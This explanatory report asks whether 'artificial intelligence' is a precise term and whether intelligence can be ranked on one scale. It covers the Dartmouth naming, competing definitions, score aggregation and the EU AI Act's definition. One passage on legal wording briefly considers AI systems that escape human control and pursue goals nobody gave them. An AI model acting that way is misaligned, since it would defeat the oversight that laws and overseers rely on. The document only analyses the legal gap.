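# Is "artificial intelligence" a precise scientific term, and can intelligence be ranked on one scale?

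## What makes a term precise and what a single scale requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the common name for computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as holding a conversation, translating a text or proving a theorem, and for the research field that builds them. People argue about whether the name refers to anything definite, and about whether all minds and machines can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent. These arguments are often mixed together, but the first is about how people use a term and the second is about whether such a ranking exists.

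Whether a term is precise and whether the thing it describes can be measured on one scale are separate questions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* points out that whether a man of 180 cm is tall has no absolute answer, yet a tape measure gives his height to the centimetre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* recounts how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a path from the loose word "warm", through the comparison "warmer than", to a temperature in degrees. Nobody had to decide exactly which baths are warm before building a thermometer. A precise term also does not guarantee a single scale. The United Nations has an exact list of member states, but it is hard to rank them by how democratic they are, since a country can hold fair elections and protect basic liberties badly. Showing that "AI" is a vague term therefore does not show that intelligence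 has no scale, nor does building a scale define "AI".

### How a term can be imprecise

A term is precise to the degree that competent users agree on its extension, the set of things it applies to. They can fail to agree for several different reasons.

People who use the same term sometimes apply it by conflicting rules. In the technical report *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls the field's working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible". Two people with incompatible definitions may disagree about whether a system counts as artificial intelligence even when both fully understand how it works.

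Ambiguity is a milder problem, because a speaker can resolve it by saying which meaning she intends. For example, "AI" can refer to a thing or to something people do. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*, proposes that an entity is an AI if it is both artificial and intelligent, in the relevant senses of those words. He contrasts this with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines AI as designing and building intelligent agents, and with John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who defined it as a science and a branch of engineering.

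Vagueness is harder to remove. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to some way of checking from cases that are borderline absolutely. A boy may look borderline obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. In contrast, no inquiry will find the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. A simple statistical spam filter is plausibly an absolute borderline case of "AI", since an engineer can know every line of its code and still hesitate over the label. She can announce a cut-off, but that changes the word's meaning for her own purposes, and other speakers need not follow her.

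A term may also lack an agreed test. David Hitchcock (2020), in a book on definition, gives the example of someone drafting a labour survey who needs a question to determine whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed. Without that question, two careful interviewers can classify the same person differently.

Finally, a term's extension (the set of things it applies to) can change over time. The everyday concept of fish once included whales, but biologists found it useful to exclude them. A term like this can be fairly precise at any one date and still mislead a reader who compares statements made decades apart.

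### Kinds of definition

Whether a definition is good depends on its purpose. A descriptive definition states what a term already means, so it is open to objection if it doesn't match existing usage. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning without any commitment to earlier uses. For example, if a statute defines "vehicle" to include bicycles, it is no objection that most people would not call a bicycle a vehicle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes a mixture of the two, which Carnap called explication. An explication keeps some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest, to make the concept more precise and more useful for some purpose.

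Most serious definitions of AI are probably of this mixed sort. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) asks that a working definition stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Carnap's list was nearly the same: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. These demands conflict. Where common usage is blurred, a sharp boundary has to depart from it, and how much departure is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. Wang's proposal, that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", has a theoretical purpose and would not work well as a dictionary definition.

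The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept with a more precise one changes the subject. Carnap answered that many problems arise from imprecise wording, so losing the original question may not matter. Both points apply to intelligence. A researcher may replace "Is this machine intelligent?" with a question that has a clear answer, but showing that the new question is the one people cared about requires a further argument.

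An operational definition specifies a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. People who accept the procedure will agree on whether the term applies. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman took this idea to an extreme, holding that a concept is just the set of operations for measuring it. Length measured by ruler and length measured by timing a light pulse would then strictly be two concepts, though Bridgman allowed one name for both as long as the results agreed. By the same reasoning, a conversation test and a puzzle test would define two concepts of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists the objections that led most philosophers to drop the doctrine. One is that it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. If intelligence is whatever a test measures, the test can never be wrong about intelligence. One can still use operational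 definitions more modestly, by treating the test as a revisable rule and asking whether it picks out the right things.

### Ranking systems that are good at different things

Suppose three AI systems take two tests, each marked out of 100. System A scores 90 on the first and 35 on the second. System B scores 60 on both, and system C scores 50 and 30.

A and B both beat C on both tests, so they dominate C, which ranks last however the two tests are weighted. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is far better on the first test and B on the second. Ranking by dominance alone therefore gives a partial order, in which some pairs are left unranked. A total order, in which any two things can be compared, would require a rule for trading one test off against the other.

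| Rule for combining the two scores | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 62.5 | 60 | 40 | A |
| Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | 51.5 | 60 | 36 | B |
| Product of the two scores | 3150 | 3600 | 1500 | B |

With equal weights, A wins by 62.5 to 60. If the second test counts for 0.7 of the total, B wins by 60 to 51.5. A and B tie when the first test has a weight of 5/11, or about 0.45, so a fairly small disagreement about the tests' importance can reverse the result. Multiplying the scores also puts B ahead, because multiplication favors balanced scores. All three rules give a total order and keep C last, but the test results do not determine which rule to use.

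This also applies to people. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several underlying dimensions. They discuss a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon that a person is intelligent if she reaches a threshold on enough dimensions, and that the more intelligent of two people is the one who reaches more thresholds. They reject it because it can ignore dominance. If both thresholds in the example are set at 30, all three systems pass both, so C ties with two systems that score higher than it on both dimensions.

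### What the numbers mean

Adding or multiplying scores makes sense only if the numbers carry more information than an order, and often they do not. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent.

- On an ordinal scale only the order counts. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and any other rising series of numbers would do as well. The step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9.
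- On an interval scale equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius is the usual example. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, yet 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length is measured on such a scale, and so is temperature in kelvins.

It is not always obvious which kind of scale one has. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, mentions questionnaires where we don't know whether the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" is the same size as the step from "agree" to "neutral". Stevens wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

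Test scores form a ratio scale when taken simply as counts of right answers, since sixty right answers are twice thirty. This makes them easy to misread as amounts of ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a maths test on which one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. The same holds for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A higher score is evidence of more ability, but the score alone cannot show how much more.

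This matters even to someone who only wants an order. If the scores of A, B and C are only ordinal measures of ability, their square roots represent the abilities just as well, since taking square roots never changes which of two scores is higher. But the square roots of A's scores add up to 15.40 and those of B's to 15.49, so B now ranks above A even though the weights are still equal. Units cause a similar problem. If the examiner marks the second test out of 200 instead of 100, plain addition gives A 160 points and B 180, so choosing a unit can amount to choosing a weight without saying so.

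Multiplying the scores avoids that difficulty, because doubling every score on one test doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But the order then depends on where each scale puts its zero. If everyone's score on the second test rises by 20 points, the products become 4950 for A and 4800 for B, which puts A ahead again. The same change would not affect the order under a weighted average, since everyone gains the same amount. Anyone who combines scores therefore has to justify the scale as well as the weights, which is harder when some abilities can only be ranked and others can be measured in amounts. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, draw on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that plausible-looking conditions on combining such mixed scales contradict each other.

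### When a single ranking is justified

A general result underlies these difficulties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply his theorem to dimensions, such as abilities, instead of voters. Suppose that each dimension supplies only an order, and that gaps on one dimension can't be compared with gaps on another. Then, with at least three things to rank and a finite number of dimensions, no rule can turn every possible set of scores into a total order while meeting three conditions: whatever is better on every dimension ranks higher, the ranking of two things depends only on their own scores, and no one dimension always decides.

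D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it implausible that most comparisons like "more intelligent overall" are incoherent, since people use them without trouble, so they look for a condition to give up. One option is to stop demanding a total order and rank by dominance alone, but they suspect that this leaves far too many pairs unranked. The other is to suppose that the dimensions carry more than an order, so that gaps are comparable. Weighted sums then become available, but infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the remaining conditions. They lean towards saying that the comparison is vague, meaning that one of A and B is at least as intelligent as the other, but it may be indeterminate which. This differs logically from saying that A and B have no order, but for anyone publishing a league table the result is much the same, since in either case the scores alone don't determine which to put first.

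*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of views. Realists, at one end, hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists, at the other, see many capacities, each tied to its own setting, with no common standard. A realist therefore has reason to look for the correct weights, while a pluralist thinks none exist. The paper acknowledges that pluralism can make the word "intelligent" too broad, because if it applies to every strategy that works in its own environment, it no longer distinguishes anything.

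The requirements for a single ranking don't depend on how that dispute is settled. Dominance is enough where it holds, as it does for C, but the more abilities one tests, the less often one system will win on all of them. Without dominance, somebody must justify a choice of weights, which they can do by appealing to a purpose. A company that wants a system for translating contracts has good reason to weight translation heavily, but the resulting ranking is only for that purpose, and another buyer may reasonably reverse it. Intelligence in general has no such purpose to set the weights, and the essay on the missing y-axis finds no canonical answer to how much mathematics should count against verbal skill. The remaining possibility is that abilities are strongly correlated. If systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, pairs like A and B are rare and most reasonable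 weights give nearly the same order. Even then, the result is only an order, and showing that its steps are equal takes a separate argument.

### The nine cases

Nine attempts to define AI or to measure intelligence follow:

1. the name "artificial intelligence", which dates from a 1955 proposal for a research project at Dartmouth College, and what people have applied it to since;
2. laws whose drafters had to say which systems they cover;
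3. Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and has to tell them apart;
4. a mathematical formula for intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, with François Chollet's reply to it;
5. the general factor, a single statistical variable that Charles Spearman drew from people's test scores;
6. a familiar diagram that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains;
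7. capability indexes, which give each AI system one number computed from its scores on many benchmarks;
8. the 2026 dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra, a model from the company OpenAI, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most mental tasks;
9. a proposal that OpenAI's leaders made in November 2026, that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with a model's success at predicting text as the suggested yardstick.

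The same questions apply to each definition or measure. What exactly does it define or measure, and which choices went into it? Were human abilities, tasks or judgement the standard, which would make the definition human-centred? Does the result support a single ranking, or only a partial one?

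## The name chosen at Dartmouth in 1955 and what it has covered since

The earliest known use of the name "artificial intelligence" is in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which John McCarthy of Dartmouth College wrote in August 1955 with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could study the subject for two months the following summer. They started from the conjecture that one can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

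The proposal lists seven aspects of "the artificial intelligence problem". Two concern computing in general, namely how to write programs that take full advantage of existing machines and how to measure the efficiency of a calculation. The other five are how a computer could use language, how a net of artificial neurons could form concepts, how a machine could improve itself, how it could form abstractions from sensory data, and whether creative thinking is competent thinking with controlled randomness added.

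The proposal does not define intelligence. It conjectures that the features of intelligence can be described precisely, but it describes none of them that way. This is a little odd, because it does define a well-defined problem as one for which it is possible to test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. By that standard its own subject is not a well-defined problem, since the proposal gives no test for whether a machine has simulated a feature of intelligence.

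One aim of the Dartmouth proposal was to have machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", which makes people the standard and, through the word "now", ties the standard to a date. McCarthy came nearer to a definition in a mailing list he sent round after the summer. "For the present purpose", he took the problem to be making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Minsky later gave a similar definition. Taken literally, McCarthy's definition is broad enough to include the calculating machines of 1956, since most people would call someone intelligent who multiplied ten-digit numbers in an instant.

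### Why McCarthy chose the name, and what others preferred

McCarthy explained his choice of name many years later. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which came out as *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he named the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", as McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference*. He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found where.

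In a 1988 remark quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), McCarthy said he also wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. He thought the field's emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept its leader, Norbert Wiener, as a guru nor to argue with him. Both this motive and the earlier one concerned which researchers the name would attract or keep at a distance, and neither required the name to define a particular kind of machine.

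Not everyone adopted the name. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. Donald Michie preferred "machine intelligence" and used it for his department at the University of Edinburgh and for a long series of workshop volumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that some people at Dartmouth disliked the new name, and that the field was already under way before 1956 if one goes by whether people were working in it rather than by what it was called.

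McCarthy claimed that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. His own account of the summer makes this hard to accept as a general rule. He recalled that the only people at Dartmouth with results from working programs were Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, and the team of Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic. McCarthy and Minsky, who had endorsed the name "artificial intelligence", "had theories". This suggests that researchers could do the work without using the name, and Wang makes the same point about the present when he argues that switching to "computer intelligence" would not resolve the trouble over what the field is about.

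### Four kinds of definition and a count of the research

By the 1990s, textbooks had filled the gap left by the proposal with several incompatible definitions. For their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorted the definitions in eight other textbooks by whether a machine is supposed to think in a certain way or only act in a certain way, and by whether it is judged against human beings or an ideal of rationality. Each of the four combinations included definitions from two textbooks.

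| | Judged against humans | Judged against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Machines that think like humans, such as the General Problem Solver, which followed human steps of reasoning | Machines that think rationally, such as Cyc, which deduces conclusions from a store of commonsense facts |
| Acting | Machines that act like humans, such as ELIZA, a chatbot of 1966 that matched patterns in what users typed | Machines that act rationally, such as the chess computer Deep Blue |

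The difference matters whenever people are irrational. For example, a program that copies human arithmetic should make slips that a program aiming at an ideal should avoid. In *Computational Intelligence*, Michael Jordan and Stuart Russell describe a similar division in the field's purpose, between an engineering discipline that creates intelligent machines and an empirical science that models human intelligence on computers.

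The examples in the table come from Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted to know which of these things researchers did. Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, went through the 1,374 scientific references in Russell and Norvig's bibliography. She set aside 378 that she could not find or that belonged to other fields, such as psychology or logic. She classified the remaining 996 by the machine each work was about, and added a class for machines modelled on animals because some robotics research fitted none of the four boxes.

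Of the 996 works, 987 (99%) aimed at ideal thinking or ideal behaviour, and only 27 modelled human thinking or behaviour. Because people sometimes reason correctly, 26 of those 27 also belong to the first group. The exception is ELIZA, which does not behave rationally. The other 961 works in the first group, 96% of the total, did not try to model people. Yet in general reference works, Sweeney found that the most common expectation of AI was machines that behave like humans.

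Her count has limits. It rests on one bibliography, and Russell and Norvig define AI as building rational agents, so their reading list probably favors such work. The ideal class is also so wide that it includes most useful programs, since a work qualifies if its machine is meant to find the right answer to a task that humans do. The references all date from 1995 or earlier, before the systems that most people now mean by AI.

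Even so, experts who disagree about the definition of AI may still agree about which papers belong to the field, a distinction that critics of the term tend to miss. The textbooks split evenly over what AI is, but nearly all the research they taught from was of one sort. These experts differed more from everybody else than from one another. Humans also had a smaller part in the research than in the public idea of it, though by Sweeney's definitions the tasks were still ones that people do, even where the standard for doing them well was mathematical.

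### Wang's working definition and the replies to it

Wang accepts that one can identify the field without defining intelligence. He writes that a dictionary can define AI as just what AI researchers have been doing, and a journal reviewer can use that definition to decide whether a submission is in scope. But he argues that it is useless as a research goal, because those researchers have been pursuing different things. Some try to reproduce the structure of the brain, and some want a machine that behaves like a person. Others want one that solves hard problems, one that performs separate mental functions such as planning and learning, or one that follows a single principle of rationality. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee achieving another. An accurate simulation of a brain might still not behave like a person, since human behaviour also depends on having a body and a history.

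Wang's own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is of the last kind. He defines "insufficient" fairly exactly. The system has limited processing power and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts what it may encounter or what users may ask of it. Adaptation means that the system uses its past experience to cope with these conditions. Wang contrasts intelligence with fixed ability, however great, so by his definition a sorting program that never makes a mistake has no intelligence.

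This would move the boundary well away from ordinary usage. It would exclude Deep Blue, which did no learning. Many language models are harder to classify. Their developers stop changing them after training, and the models then adjust to what a user writes during a conversation without changing permanently. It is not obvious from the definition whether that is enough adaptation, although a sharp boundary was one of Wang's own requirements.

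Several researchers replied to Wang's article in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, where it had appeared. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, makes a similar complaint about exactness, that a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand Wang's definition. His main objection is to having only one definition. He holds a "big tent" view, that the field benefits from many working definitions and from some research with none. He prefers the description in a 2016 report he co-wrote, which calls AI a science and a set of technologies inspired by the ways people sense, learn, reason and act, though typically operating quite differently. He also thinks that AI is not one thing, so lawmakers should regulate particular technologies sector by sector.

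Stone's description is no more precise than Wang's, since almost any program could be described as partly inspired by human reasoning. But Stone is describing a field that already exists, while Wang is choosing a target for a research project, so they can both be right about most of what they say. They do disagree about whether having many targets harms the field. Wang says it leaves researchers unable to agree on milestones or tests. Stone thinks a narrow definition would do more harm by excluding good work, though neither offers much evidence.

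Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang promised to define the research area of AI but defined only intelligence in general. The criticism seems fair, because a theory of intelligence does not settle whether a paper on face recognition belongs to AI. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, are friendlier, and suggest only that success at tasks should count for somewhat more. Wang considers a system adaptive if it adjusts to its experience, even if the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin point out that their change would better fit how people apply the word "intelligence" to animals and human experts.

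### The AI effect

A common definition of AI is getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Wang points out that as soon as a program solves such a problem, the problem no longer requires a human mind, so the program does not count as AI. He cites Douglas Hofstadter and Roger Schank for the resulting slogan, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The tendency to stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it is called the AI effect.

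Chess is the standard example. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took forty, and when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM claimed on its web pages about the match that the machine did not use AI. Sweeney remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by AI, since Deep Blue could evaluate 100 million positions a second and made no attempt to model human thought. In the personal essay *AI is not AI is not AI*, Dahlgren lists calculators and spell checkers among other things that people once considered AI.

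People call the chatbots on their phones AI, so the slogan is not literally true of how they use the term. If it were, the term would be empty, because at every date it would apply only to programs that do not exist. A weaker version, that AI is whatever machines have only recently learned to do, fits better. The term would then resemble "the tallest building in the world", which refers to different buildings in different decades but is clear in each of them. "AI" would be less clear than that, because "recently" is vague, but it would still apply to existing programs.

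The weaker version does not fit everything either. Chess programs never altogether lost the name. Sweeney counted research on chess, checkers and Go as AI, and the linguist Emily Bender included systems for playing chess in a list of current AI technologies. IBM's denial shows how one company chose to describe one product, and IBM had a history with the word. McCarthy recalled that the company became intolerant of AI in 1959 and stayed so until about 1983. The label can also come back. Willison, writing in 2024, remembers that five to ten years earlier people in industry tended to avoid "AI" and say "machine learning" or "deep learning". He says this changed when large language models, systems that generate text by predicting what comes next, arrived. The solving of problems does not explain that return. What counts as AI therefore depends on the date and the speaker, and fashion accounts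 for some of the change.

The chess case can also be explained without any change in the meaning of the word. People may have believed that good chess required flexible thought, then learned from Deep Blue that fast search was enough. Wang observes that people usually do not consider solving a problem by trying every possibility intelligent, even when the method works perfectly. Similarly, someone who stops believing a stage performer is telepathic after seeing how the trick works has not changed the meaning of "telepathy". Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether people withdraw the word when a machine succeeds or only when they learn how it succeeded. Deep Blue cannot settle this, because the public learned of its success and its method together.

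### Whether "AI" is a marketing label

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. On her account, it began as a marketing term because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would unite their diverse problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from cybernetics. She argues that they called their central claim a conjecture and so avoided having to support it or define its terms. The name now covers programs that predict protein shapes, recommend products, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. She writes that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, but that grouping them suggests a single technology that does all of this and can learn flexibly.

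Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that most of what the public calls AI is machine learning, and that the label confuses imitating human intelligence with building useful large-scale systems. In 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown's law school announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in its work and would instead say what a given technology is and how it works. Willison quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says that marketers and executives use the label because the public misunderstands it, which leads investors to expect large profits and customers to expect the product to solve their problems.

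The historical part of Bender's argument is largely right, and McCarthy's own recollections support it. He wanted a name that would attract attention. But a term chosen for that reason can still refer to something. People choose names for new fields partly to attract money and colleagues, and some of those names later identify a subject quite well. Calling an unproved claim a conjecture in a research proposal isn't evasive either, though it would be evasive to treat the claim later as established.

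Her claim that the systems are all separate and purpose-built was true of most AI for most of the field's history, and it is still true of programs that predict protein shapes or match faces. It is no longer true of everything on her list. She lists translation software and text generators separately, but one large language model now translates, writes prose, answers questions about photographs and writes computer code. It is still true, more narrowly, that a buyer who hears "AI" cannot tell whether a product is such a general model or a face-matching program that shares only the label with it.

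A common reply is that the name of a field need not be precise. Biologists have no agreed definition of life and still argue about whether viruses are alive, without any great harm to biology. Wang concedes that physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, not from an initial definition. This answers anyone who thinks that vagueness alone discredits AI research, but it is less effective against Bender. Living things on Earth share a chemistry and a common descent whatever anyone calls them, so biologists had a real grouping to study before they could define it. Bender disputes that the systems called AI share anything comparable, and Wang adds that researchers in other sciences at least agree on which problems to study.

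Defenders can reply that the term has been used for a fairly stable set of aims. The 1955 proposal listed machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and researchers are still working on them. Willison calls the proposal's opening conjecture a strong definition that suits today's models, but this is generous because the conjecture doesn't define intelligence. The methods have changed far more than the aims. By Wang's account, outsiders have at various times identified AI with theorem proving, expert systems, neural networks and deep learning. The term has therefore been more consistent as a name for a set of aims than as a name for a technique.

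Appleton's *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* reports that people who work in the field rarely say "AI" and use more exact terms for particular techniques, such as "reinforcement learning" or "large language model". Willison tried writing "large language model" instead of "AI" but gave it up. The term was accurate, but most readers did not know it, so he had to explain it in every article, and it was already becoming less apt as models began to handle images as well as text. He concluded that "AI" was good enough and that people should stop objecting to it. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he withdrew his call to stop objecting. He wrote that there are many good arguments against the term and that using it anyway was his personal decision, because he would rather spend his time explaining what the systems can do.

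Narrower terms such as "machine learning" also vary in how precise they are. Georgetown's privacy centre gave up "machine learning" along with "AI", evidently because it thought the narrower term was misleading too. How specific a speaker needs to be depends on what the listener has to decide. "AI" is specific enough for a student deciding which department to apply to. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know what the program does, what data its makers trained it on and how often it is wrong, and would need to know this even if everyone agreed on what "AI" meant.

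## Laws that had to say what AI is

A hospital can choose software to read X-rays without deciding whether it is AI, but a court applying a law on AI has to decide, because a company has duties under that law only if its product counts as AI. The best-known such law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Companies that break its prohibitions risk fines of up to 7% of their annual worldwide turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025).

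Article 3(1) of the Act defines an "AI system" in one long sentence. *AI know it when AI see it*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, splits the definition into seven elements.

| Element of the definition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A machine-based system | People and animals, but no computer program |
| Designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" | At most, tools that need a person to direct every step |
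| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" |
| Works for "explicit or implicit objectives" | Very little, since nearly all software has some purpose |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Software that does not infer, whatever that means |
| Outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Nothing, because these are only examples |
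| Outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments | Only outputs that affect nothing |

The definition depends almost entirely on inference, because its autonomy element requires so little. Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Wayne Law Review*, illustrates this with someone who tells a computer to display a picture of a dog. That person does not choose the colour of each of the two million pixels, so the program already sets many details without supervision.

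The definition also leaves unclear what counts as one "system". For example, an app that hires outdoor workers might need a weather app to estimate how many to hire. The Act treats hiring as a high-risk use and imposes duties on testing, data quality and human oversight. The definition doesn't settle whether the weather app is part of the hiring system and shares those duties.

The Act does not define "infer" either. It explains the word in Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU laws. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling, and the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. Weitzel calls the contrast with basic data processing incoherent. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a machine which only reads, writes and moves along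 a paper tape can carry out any computation a modern computer can. On this argument, even the largest language model works by doing a large amount of basic data processing.

The argument seems too broad. It would also imply that people can't tell a novel from an alphabet, because every novel consists of letters. A court can consider what a whole program does and how its makers produced it, however simple its smallest steps are. The real problem is that the recital doesn't indicate how much learning or reasoning is enough to count as AI.

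### Where the wording came from

The EU's first attempt, in a 2020 White Paper, was much looser, describing AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, an essay that disputes the claim in its title, quotes the Dutch group ALLAI's reply that this description covers any software ever written. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, statistical methods and search. After much debate and lobbying, legislators dropped the list and borrowed from the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

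In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Australia, Chile and Peru used this wording, as did the US Congress in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The OECD later replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU adopted that version.

The change matters for systems that escape human control. Weitzel points out that under the older wording, a system pursuing goals nobody gave it would no longer legally count as AI, so the rules meant to restrain it would stop applying. He thinks the newer wording leaves the same gap, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. That reading is probably too narrow, because a system can learn an objective from its training data without anyone stating it, and under Recital 12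 a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

An earlier American statute, the defence authorisation act for 2019, lists five descriptions of AI rather than choosing one, and includes systems that fit any of them. One description covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Others cover systems designed to think or act like a human and systems designed to act rationally, which together make up most of Russell and Norvig's table. The statute thus keeps the comparison with humans, whereas the OECD and EU definitions make no comparison with human intelligence.

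### Four systems under the EU definition

The European Commission approved its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in draft in February and issued the final text in July. The guidelines describe some software that falls outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) summarises the four excluded groups: basic data processing; classical heuristics (hand-written problem-solving rules); systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation; and simple prediction, such as estimating future stock prices by taking an average.

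A pocket calculator is not an AI system under the EU AI Act, because its makers wrote every rule it follows and it learns nothing. Weitzel thinks the wording of Article 3(1) alone would probably cover it, so the exclusion depends on the recitals and the guidelines.

A regression in a spreadsheet is harder to classify. Suppose a shop owner enters ten years of sales and has the spreadsheet fit a straight line through them. The program calculates the line's slope and starting height from the data, then uses them to predict next year's sales. This is learning from data on a tiny scale. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* reports that regression systems in the excluded group have the capacity to infer but do not exceed basic data processing. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic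 data processing.

The shop owner has little to worry about in either case, but a bank might have more. Many banks use logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to decide who gets a loan, and judging creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?* lists linear regression among the excluded tools, which suggests that the bank's model might be excluded too. Orrick describes the exclusion more narrowly, with the example of a program that manages bandwidth in a telecommunications network. Under that description, the bank's model probably would not be excluded.

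**A chess engine** may fall inside or outside the Act's definition of AI, depending on how its programmers built it and not on how well it plays. The guidelines exclude engines that rely only on minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply. Deep Blue, which IBM denied used AI, would probably have been outside. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would be inside. The free engine Stockfish judged positions by hand-written rules until 2020, when its developers added a small neural network trained on examples. That update would probably have made it AI under the Act.

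Recital 12 also counts as AI certain logic-based systems that reason from a symbolic description of a task. This creates some tension too, because a minimax chess program has such a description, namely the board and the rules.

A chatbot built on a large language model clearly falls within the definition because it learned from text how to produce its answers. It qualifies even though its developers stopped changing it after training, since adaptiveness is optional. ELIZA, the 1966 chatbot, would probably fall outside the definition because it followed a short script of hand-written rules.

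Under the definition and guidelines, it is clear whether systems at the two extremes count as AI, but doubtful for those in between. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* presents them as a text that will change with experience.

### One hundred documents compared

Weitzel collected one hundred laws, strategies and declarations from sixty-two countries and international bodies to see how other lawmakers had defined AI. He found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts, think tanks and searches by country. He then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme.

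| What the document contains | Documents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| What the AI runs on, such as a machine | 48 |
| The word "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
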